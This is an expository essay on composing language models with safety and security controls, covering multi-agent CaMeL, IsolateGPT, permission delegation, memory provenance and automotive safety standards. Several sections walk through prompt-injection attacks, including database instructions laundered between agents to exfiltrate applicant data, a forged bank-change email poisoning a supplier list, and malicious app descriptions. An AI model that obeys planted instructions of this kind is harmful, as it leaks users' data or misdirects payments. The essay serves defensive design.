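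In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether ordinary programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually good, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. Programmers apparently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

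Language models often share much of their training data as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The models a company would most like to use as checkers may therefore be the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

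An attacker makes the models' errors more correlated, because all three models read the same invoice and he can look for wording that deceives at least two of them. Voting also cannot guarantee a correct result for every possible model, since three hostile models could all choose the thief's bank account. Voting can reduce accidental errors, but the company should measure how often the models fail together before relying on it.

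### A trusted controller in reserve

Some systems, such as aircraft, have to keep working after a check fails. Lui Sha (2001) described the Simplex architecture for such systems in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers can verify. A monitor lets the complex controller operate until it is about to put the system in an unsafe state, then switches control to the simple one. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the older 747's.

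The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers work out the recoverable states, those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor allows a command only if the system will still be in a recoverable state afterwards. If the system starts in one, it remains in one after every step, whatever the complex controller does. The complex controller could therefore be a language model without being part of the TCB for safety. The TCB would still include the monitor, the simple controller and the engineers' calculation.

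Suppose a model drives a delivery vehicle towards a wall at a steady 20 metres per second, and the trusted controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor's threshold for braking must be at least 42 metres from the wall, or more if the model could still accelerate. If braking starts at 30 metres, the vehicle will hit the wall even if the brakes work perfectly.

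Simplex therefore needs both a safe fallback and enough time to reach it. Once an agent has emailed a secret to a stranger, no fallback can undo it, so the monitor must act before the email goes out. For the invoice company, the fallback is to hold a payment until the clerk can handle it, which breaks none of the company's three rules. But a hostile model could fail the check on all 200 invoices and leave the clerk with almost 17 hours of work a day. If the company adds a rule that it must pay within thirty days, it will also need enough clerks to do the work without the model.

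## Chains of models, tools and memory

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the invoice company adds a second agent, which reads suppliers' emails and updates the account numbers on the approved list. This agent has no access to the payment service. The payment service still refuses any account that is not on the list, whatever the invoice reader writes. Someone who reviewed only the new agent or only the payment service could reasonably approve it.

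A thief then emails the company in the name of Acme, one of the 400 suppliers, to say that Acme has a new bank account. The agent replaces Acme's account number on the list with the thief's. If the payment service compares the number on each invoice with the list, the thief still has to send a forged invoice with the new number. If the service takes the number from the list, which was the safer design while no model could edit the list, the company pays him when Acme's next genuine invoice arrives.

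The check works as before, but a stranger can now choose what it compares against. The most that could be misdirected in a day is still 250,000 euros, but anyone could now receive it, not just the suppliers. Limiting each supplier to one payment of 5,000 euros a day would slow the thief down, but he could still collect the full 250,000 by changing fifty entries. Purchase orders and delivery records would keep the amounts correct, but the company would still pay the thief the money it owed Acme.

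The second agent is now part of the TCB for the rule about accounts because it wrote the list, even though it never handles a payment. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases like this, in which a later stage accepts an earlier stage's output without checking it independently.

### Connecting two secure systems

The company's mistake is easy to find, because one agent had write access it should not have had. Connecting two systems can also break a policy even when both satisfy the same precise definition of security.

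Generalized noninterference extends the secrecy form of noninterference to systems that can behave in several ways on the same input. It requires that whatever the public sees would still have been possible with different secret inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two systems with this property can produce a system without it.

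Suppose machines A and B exchange confidential messages all day. A sends *a* messages to B, and B sends *b* messages to A. Each machine picks its number at random, with odd and even equally likely. A also receives *s* secret messages from outside. At five o'clock each machine publicly announces whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even.

Neither announcement reveals anything by itself, because the machine's own random messages are as likely to make the total odd as even. But both machines have counted the messages that passed between them:

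A's total = *s* + *a* + *b*

B's total = *a* + *b*

*s* is odd if the two announcements differ and even if they agree. An outsider who knows that A received at most one secret message can now tell whether it received one. The random messages had hidden *s* much as an encryption key hides a message, and B's announcement reveals the key.

The leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its messages to a third machine instead, the totals would be *s* + *a* and *a* + *b*, and the outsider could not work out *s* without knowing *b*. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved a conjecture by McCullough that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback.

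McCullough's solution was a stronger condition called restrictiveness. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), he argued for it partly because connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. Neither machine in the example is restrictive, because a secret message that arrived just before five o'clock would change the announcement unless the machine had time to send another message to compensate.

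Information also passes both ways between agents when one delegates work to another and acts on the reply. A designer therefore can't assume that a guarantee proved for one agent holds for a group.

### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines systems in which one CaMeL agent can call another as a tool. The calling agent then acts as the other agent's user, and CaMeL trusts whatever the user writes.

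In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent called the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The orchestrator assigns work to a database agent and a notification agent, and all three run CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The database contains an attacker's instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

1. The database agent fetches the records. Its planner never sees them, so the instruction has no effect.
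2. The orchestrator has its reader model summarise the records. Its planner doesn't see them either.
3. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent's planner reads that whole sentence as its user's request, including the attacker's instruction, and writes a program that also sends the email.

Each agent followed its own plan, which came only from what the agent took to be its user's words. The paper calls this boundary laundering.

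Almost any such system has this weakness. The paper proves that if a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to use one tool and pass the result to another. An agent that reads untrusted data can then include it in its instructions to a subordinate. If the agent has no subordinate, its superior can call it to get the data, then call it again with the data in the instructions.

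The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data in every call between agents. In simplified form, the orchestrator's call changes from the first line to the second:

```
notify(f"Send this to Julie: {summary}")
notify("Send the summary to Julie", variables={"summary": summary})
```

The interpreter blocks the call if the instruction depends on the output of any tool. The notification agent's planner receives only the fixed sentence, and its program fetches the summary while running. The summary keeps its record of sources when it passes between agents, so a policy can still check where it came from.

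The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
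| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering. That is too few to show how much the repair would help against someone who deliberately targeted the boundary between agents. The job-applicant attack is better evidence of the weakness, and the rule about instructions is a better reason to expect the repair to work.

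That rule depends on the interpreter tracking which values came from tools. Multi-CaMeL still has the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, which misses some influence from branches that a program does not take. According to the Multi-CaMeL paper, its current software may therefore fail to enforce the rule in some cases. The paper's argument also covers only agents arranged as a tree, in which each has a single superior. Shared memory and agents that call each other in circles remain open problems.

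The extra restriction reduces task completion much less than CaMeL itself does. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these two reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Some failures occurred when an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The superior's program had been written in advance, so it continued as if the data were right.

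Like single-agent CaMeL, multi-CaMeL protects the values in a plan only if a policy checks them. Without that check, an orchestrator at the invoice company could correctly pass on the instruction "update Acme's account" with the thief's number as a variable, and the second agent would put that number on the list.

### IsolateGPT and its app descriptions

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem with apps that outside developers write for a language model. If all the apps share one model, a malicious ride-sharing app could instruct it to inflate a competitor's fares. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model in a separate process. A central hub carries messages between the apps in fixed formats and asks for the user's permission. Ordinary code moves the messages, so injected text cannot redirect them. About three quarters of the requests tested took less than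 30% longer with this design.

The hub also contains a planner, a model that reads a description of each app, written by the app's developer, and decides which apps a request needs. Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted these descriptions. But they also assume that an attacker can trick users into installing an app from outside the official store, where there may be nobody to vet its description.

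*ACE* (2025) later reported that malicious app descriptions could manipulate IsolateGPT's planner. The attack didn't need to break the barrier between apps, because the planner reads the descriptions by design. ACE instead plans using only trusted components, then checks the finished plan against the user's rules about where information may go. IsolateGPT's separate processes still limit what one app can do to another directly, but they can't stop a developer from influencing the plan through an app's description.

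### Permissions passed between agents

Agents also pass permissions to subordinate agents, which may end up with more than their tasks require. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that keeps the permissions for each session in a signed record outside the models. A gateway checks every tool call against this record, and no message from a model, a document or another agent can grant permission. The trusted parts are the service that identifies users and agents, the software that makes and enforces decisions, the signed policy, the approval service and the audit log.

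An agent's permissions have four parts: the resources it may use (R), the kinds of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). When an agent with one set of permissions hands work to an agent whose role has another, the second agent receives

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

It can use only what both sets allow, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. Each resource also has a score for the damage its misuse could do, and each session has a damage budget. An agent can reach a resource only if the score fits within what remains of the budget. If BR(pᵢ) is the set of resources that the agent at position i in a chain can reach, Muruaga proves that

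BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

Possible damage therefore cannot grow at a handover, though it can stay the same. The proof relies on counting what earlier agents have spent against each agent's budget, and it compares agents only along a single chain. If an orchestrator with 250,000 euros left to spend gave that limit to each of two subordinates, they could spend 500,000 between them unless both drew on the same account.

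The proof takes the damage scores as given. The invoice company might give its supplier list a low score because it looks like an address book. But the payment service relies on the list, so changing it could misdirect 250,000 euros a day. The proof would still be valid with the low score, but the company would have underestimated its risk.

A separate theorem covers combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email. Muruaga assumes that the gateway checks actions one at a time against a fixed list of prohibited pairs, and that for every forbidden outcome, the list includes at least one pair of actions the outcome requires. Under those conditions, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, because the outcome would require both actions in a listed pair and the gateway would refuse the second.

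The full list stopped all 544 simulated data thefts in one collection, but when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The list also can't stop harm that takes only one permitted action, such as paying an approved supplier the wrong amount. In 510 other cases from the same collection, 60.4% of the attacks still succeeded.

Muruaga also tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into 609 AgentDojo runs, after the first legitimate call, so that the test didn't depend on a model falling for an injection. None of the attempts to steal data succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed or added records. In separate tests, the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and by 13.9 without it. Nobody has yet checked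 the two theorems by machine.

The record of earlier actions lasts only for one session. In one of Muruaga's own tests, an agent read a document in one session and sent it out in another, and the gateway allowed both. The attack using the false Acme email could succeed through the same gap, because the list change and the payment might happen days apart.

### Memory between sessions

Many agents keep notes, so a sentence from a web page can affect what an agent does weeks later, when nothing in the new conversation looks suspicious. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats this memory as untrusted by default and labels each stored item by its source. It labels what the user typed as trusted, and anything from a tool, a web page or pasted text as untrusted. The agent can read its own notes, but they don't authorise a sensitive action. If the user confirms an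 untrusted item, the system makes a new copy labelled "confirmed" and leaves the original unchanged.

The main model can't read untrusted items. A separate reader model searches them, and the main model receives only a reference to the result. Jiang and colleagues give an example that runs over two sessions:

1. A user asks about a dentist, and the agent searches the web. One result contains an instruction to forward the user's saved files to a stranger. The system stores the page as untrusted.
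2. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to their sister. The reader searches the memory, and the main model receives a reference without knowing what it contains.
3. The main model asks to send an email with that reference as the text. The system shows the user exactly what the reference contains. The user can approve a phone number or reject the planted instruction.

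The first of PerMIT's two main theorems is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. This assumes that users approve only what they intend to send.

The other theorem is a form of noninterference with an exception for the screen. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input, random choices and readable memory, but any differences in the untrusted memory. Let D be everything the system displays for review, together with the user's decisions, and let B be the main model's behaviour. Then

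D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

A poisoned memory therefore cannot change what the model does unless it also changes something on the screen. Lean has checked both theorems for the single-user case, but not whether the software matches the mathematical model.

An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose, the date or the other values in the same call. Suppose a clerk approves 4,800 euros for a payment to Acme, and later approves another supplier's account for a 60-euro bill. The agent could then pay 4,800 euros to the second supplier without asking again. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that approved values can combine in this way, and suggest reviewing combinations as future work.

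The researchers tested PerMIT on a collection of attacks that plant an instruction in memory for a later session. When a language model approved or rejected requests in the user's place, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the four main models in the principal test. When the system approved every request automatically, the attacks succeeded only 10% of the time with two of the models and never with the other two, so few attacks tested the approver's judgement. The approving models also wrongly rejected between 8.2% and 32.2% of harmless requests, depending on the pair of models. The researchers did not search for attacks adapted to the approving models.

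PerMIT can also share memory between users. Once enough people have approved an item for a tool, others can use it with that tool without confirming it themselves. Under one set of assumptions about reviewers, Jiang and colleagues calculate that each attempt to get a poisoned item approved this way has at most a 0.9% chance of success. The risk is higher if there are repeated attempts or if reviewers make the same mistakes.

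The invoice company's supplier list is also a memory, because one agent writes to it and the payment service reads it later. The company could label each new account number from an email as untrusted and hold payments to it until a clerk confirms the change. The clerk should confirm it by phoning Acme on a phone number the company had before the email arrived. Seeing the account number would not help the clerk much, because the thief's account number looks like any other.

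If each supplier changes banks once every five years, the clerk would make about 80 calls a year, or one every three working days. That is far less work than checking 200 invoices a day. The second agent could still draft the changes, but only the clerk could put them on the list. The rule about accounts would again hold for every possible model, and the TCB would include the clerk and the company's phone records.

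## How safety and security standards rate mixed systems

Safety engineers faced a version of the weakest-link question long before anyone connected a language model to a payment service. One computer in a car may both control the brakes and play music, and building the music player as carefully as the brakes would be wasteful. Under the standards for such systems, all the software must meet the requirements for the most critical part, unless the engineers can show that the other parts cannot interfere with it.

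### The highest rating applies unless the parts are independent

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which concerns physical harm from malfunctioning equipment. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, has grades from ASIL A to ASIL D and a further category, QM, for software with no safety role. Developers must specify, build and test software more rigorously at higher grades.

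*AXI-REALM* (2025), a paper on hardware for regulating memory traffic, describes the IEC 61508 rule for safety functions that share a computer. Engineers must treat every function as having the highest safety level among them, unless they can demonstrate that the functions are independent in both memory and time and can control any violation of that independence. In cars, the rule also covers software with no safety role, according to *Corruption of Memory Content*, a white paper from TASKING, which makes automotive programming tools. The same rule applies in aviation, where developers must certify even minor software to the level of the most critical application on the machine if they don't use partitioning, as *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) explains.

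Under the minimum formula, the parts' grades are fixed and the lowest one sets the grade of the whole. Certifiers instead start from the grade the whole system needs and raise the requirements on its parts. If a music player can interfere with an ASIL D brake, for example, the player's developers have to work to ASIL D too.

ISO 26262 uses the term "freedom from interference" for independence. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) explains that one element is free from interference by another if no failure of the second can cause the first to fail. This is close to the test of whether a policy holds for every possible model, but in practice ruling out every failure is often a weaker requirement than ruling out every behaviour. Guidance for IEC 61508 assessors from CASS (2023) calls for defences against common causes of failure wherever the failure mechanism is credible. A faulty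 music player is unlikely to produce exactly the false message that would disable the brakes, but an attacker who controlled the player would try to send it.

### A music player beside an emergency brake

*Safety Issues of Integrating IVI and ADAS functionality*, by Schneider and Nett, describes a prototype that runs a car's infotainment (its music, maps and screens) and its driver assistance on the same hardware. Suppose such a car's emergency brake has 50,000 lines of code and must meet ASIL D, while its infotainment system has 10 million lines and is rated QM. Without freedom from interference, the manufacturer would have to develop all 10.05 million lines to ASIL D, about 200 times as much code as the brake alone.

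The brake's software checks the road every 10 milliseconds and needs 3 milliseconds of processor time to do so. The driver can also use the touchscreen to choose how early a collision warning sounds. The manufacturer has to rule out all three kinds of interference that ISO 26262 lists:

| Kind of interference | What could go wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The infotainment overwrites the brake's record of the distance to the car ahead | Hardware that blocks writes outside the infotainment's own memory |
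| Timing and execution | Decoding a video keeps the processor busy, so the brake reacts late | A schedule that reserves 4 of every 10 milliseconds for the brake |
| Exchange of information | The infotainment sends a corrupted or absurd warning distance | A check that accepts only three preset distances, all of them safe |

A delay of 300 milliseconds would matter, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 9 metres in that time. Car makers therefore also use an external watchdog, a device that raises an error if the software fails to reach certain points in the right order and on time. *AUTOSAR Functional Safety Do they rule each other out* (2014) adds that the operating system takes on the rating of the safety application, because it decides when that application runs. In this example, the operating system and the memory protection must both meet ASIL D, which requires dedicated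 hardware for memory protection.

Timing is the hardest of the three to isolate. Programs in separate partitions still share caches and connections to memory. Even if the infotainment runs on another processor core, it can flood the memory with video, and the brake's 3 milliseconds of work might then take 4.5, more than the 4 reserved for it. *Jiao* (2026) measured the effect of isolation on a robot controller that should run once every millisecond. Isolation made the intervals between runs much more regular and reduced the longest delays, but an ASIL D case needs an upper limit on the delay, which a measurement alone can't establish.

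The manufacturer has to prove independence. Under CASS, assessors look for a clear distinction between safety and other functions, a justification for where the developers drew the line, and evidence that the parts do not interfere. Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities* describes the analysis that ISO 26262 requires, in which engineers check whether each part of the unrated channel could make the rated channel fail. The chip maker admits this takes a lot of work, but it takes much less than rebuilding 10 million lines of code.

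Suppose the manufacturer adds a language model to the infotainment system so that drivers can choose the warning distance by voice. Even if the model misunderstands the driver or an attacker controls it, it can only select one of three safe distances. The manufacturer can therefore argue for independence without evidence about the model, and the model can stay in the QM category.

### Separation kernels and MILS

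In 1981 John Rushby proposed a similar approach for computers that handle secrets. His separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one machine into partitions and allows only listed information flows between them. The partitions then behave much like separate computers joined by a few known cables.

The MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security) architecture builds on this idea. It allows untrusted components, but data can pass from one security domain to another only through an evaluated monitor. At each boundary inside a machine, the monitor must meet essentially the requirements that Anderson set for a reference monitor.

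The invoice company could put its model, a checking program and the payment service in three partitions. The kernel would allow messages from the model to the checker and from the checker to the payment service, but none directly from the model to the payment service. The company could then replace the model without re-evaluating the kernel or the checker. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) lists easier replacement of components as a benefit of partitioning. This is useful for language models because their suppliers release new versions every few months.

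The builders of seL4, a small kernel for high-assurance systems, have a similar aim. *It's Time* (2016) describes changes to seL4 that would let people assure critical components independently of less critical ones.

A kernel controls only where messages go, so a wrong amount can still pass through a perfect one by the approved route.

A design that satisfies a safety assessor may still fail a security review. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022) gives two meanings for separation in time. For safety, one partition's use of a resource must not make it less available to another. For security, a partition must not even be able to detect whether another is using the resource. A brake partition that always runs on time meets the safety condition, but the infotainment partition might still be able to detect small slowdowns whenever the brake is active. Two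 partitions could use such slowdowns as a hidden channel to exchange secrets.

### NIST on the trustworthiness of a whole

NIST's current guide to engineering secure systems, published in November 2022, includes a principle called compositional trustworthiness. Under this principle, engineers may not infer how trustworthy a combination is from claims about its parts. Even when every part is trustworthy, NIST warns against assuming that the whole is as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. Engineers have to assess the combination as a single element for a given function.

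This is stricter than NIST's 2020 catalogue of safeguards, which allows the weakest-link rule as a conservative assumption. The later wording is the safer guide, since McCullough's two machines each kept their secrets when run alone and leaked them when connected. But assessing a whole system as one element takes a lot of work, and MILS exists largely so that people can evaluate components separately. The two approaches are compatible if the separation between components has been proved, because assessors of the whole system can then concentrate on the permitted flows.

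Under a second principle, commensurate trustworthiness, each element should be as trustworthy as the worst effect of its failure requires. The invoice model therefore needs far less evidence that it is trustworthy once the payment service pays only for delivered orders. The agent that edits the supplier list needs much more, because its failure could misdirect 250,000 euros a day.

NIST also allows designers to assume that an element needs no protection from more trustworthy ones. The payment service must therefore protect itself from the model but need not treat the clerk as an attacker. NIST cautions that this assumption fails if the trusted person is malicious.

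The company could not obtain a certificate by following these principles, since NIST asks readers not to use them to judge conformance. NIST published them the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably did not write them with language models in mind.

### Guidance on AI in safety systems

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, as the controller of equipment with a conventional safety function around it, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it gives information without setting requirements.

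Engineers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety if science already explains the relationship the model has learned. A model that predicts a motor's temperature from its current might qualify. No such theory explains the relationship between an arbitrary document and the right response to it. The report also lists obstacles to verifying AI, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour.

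The report covers robust training and the protection of data and parameters for the model itself. It also covers measures in the surrounding system, including a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits, mechanisms that detect when to switch to an alternative, and redundancy. The supervision function and switching mechanisms closely resemble the Simplex architecture.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. Work on the first part, which covers the same three uses, began in February 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, says the document also addresses how security threats can affect safety. This matters for language models because a prompt injection attack can look like an ordinary malfunction.

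CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued in December 2025 by nine agencies from seven countries, gives official advice for factories, dams and other infrastructure. It places sensors and other field devices at level 0 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machinery.

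A model that only drafts maintenance schedules at level 4 has no connection to the valves, but it can still affect the machinery through the people who rely on its output. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI too much may miss safety information that the AI has missed. If a model's summary omits a pump's rising temperature, for instance, the operator might not inspect the pump. An automatic shut-off that measures the temperature itself would still work. The model is independent of the safety function only if that function does not rely on someone noticing what the model left out.

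### How practitioners contain models

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in March and April 2026 with eighteen senior practitioners in fields including telecommunications, defence, cars, banking and government. Some organisations relied on measuring results in use, some on disciplined engineering, and some on accepting errors within statistical limits. Others treated the model as untrusted and put their trust in the architecture around it, an approach the researchers call containment-based trust.

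In the clearest example, the platform lead for a national government's digital services said that the model never sees real personal data, because software masks the data first. About 94% of his development staff used AI tools daily while the organisation was still writing its policies. A telecommunications architect wanted the AI that produces an output and the AI that checks it to be developed separately. A defence architect kept facts in a conventional data layer and used the model only to interpret them.

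These measures offer different degrees of protection. If the masking software catches every name and number, no model can leak them. A separately developed AI checker gives no such guarantee, since different models' errors are often correlated. The defence system's data layer can keep the stored facts correct, but the model may still misreport them. In an internal test, a prompt injection made that system "talk about puppies instead of ships". The architect's only remedy was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

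Containment is also expensive because it can require duplicate models and separate data stores. Bosch and colleagues found that organisations with less demanding needs tended to accept weaker methods instead.

The study is good evidence that some organisations already work this way, but not that containment succeeds. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and did not aim for a representative sample. Participants described their own organisations, and nobody tested their accounts by attacking the systems. Many of the answers concern AI that helps people write software, which is a different problem from a model running inside a finished product. The researchers used language models to help summarise the interviews, but treated the transcripts as authoritative.

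One participant, who designs driver-assistance software, was helping to write ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for assuring AI in cars. He said it formalises how developers manage and trace data. He also said that assurance methods were several steps behind the products already in use, and that "we don't have trustworthiness at all".

### When the model's output is the safety function

His target was a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Suppose that a car maker wanted to demonstrate this rate for a model by driving alone. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁸, the maker needs

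t = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 300 million hours

without one failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years. If the maker changed the model during that time, it would need a reason to believe that the earlier hours still counted. Even a complete test would apply only to roads and weather like those in the test, and not to a sign that someone had altered to deceive the model.

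The manufacturer needs none of this evidence for the voice assistant, because the brake works whatever the assistant does. But if the manufacturer uses a model to decide whether a pedestrian is ahead, the brake fails whenever the model misses one. The memory protection and the schedule can't prevent this even when both work perfectly, because the wrong answer reaches the brake through the intended channel. The manufacturer therefore cannot claim freedom from interference, and the model has to meet ASIL D.

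The manufacturer could instead keep a conventional radar brake and allow the model only to add braking, so that the model could no longer prevent the radar from stopping the car. ISO's *Road vehicles -- Functional safety* (2018), the ninth part of ISO 26262, allows an ASIL D requirement to be divided between an ASIL D element and a QM one, but the ASIL D element must then meet the whole requirement alone.

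The model could still brake when the motorway ahead is empty and a lorry is close behind. To reduce the danger, the manufacturer might limit the model to slowing the car by 2 metres per second squared for one second, with a pause before it may brake again. A false alarm at 30 metres per second would then slow the car only to 28 metres per second. The manufacturer would have to show that this is safe in traffic, but could do so without knowing how often the model is wrong.

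The limit also restricts what the model can contribute. If the manufacturer added the model because radar misses some pedestrians, a slowdown of 2 metres per second will often be too little to save them. Allowing the model to brake hard would save more of them, but would also make its false alarms dangerous. The manufacturer then needs either another trustworthy way to detect those pedestrians or enough evidence to rely on the model.
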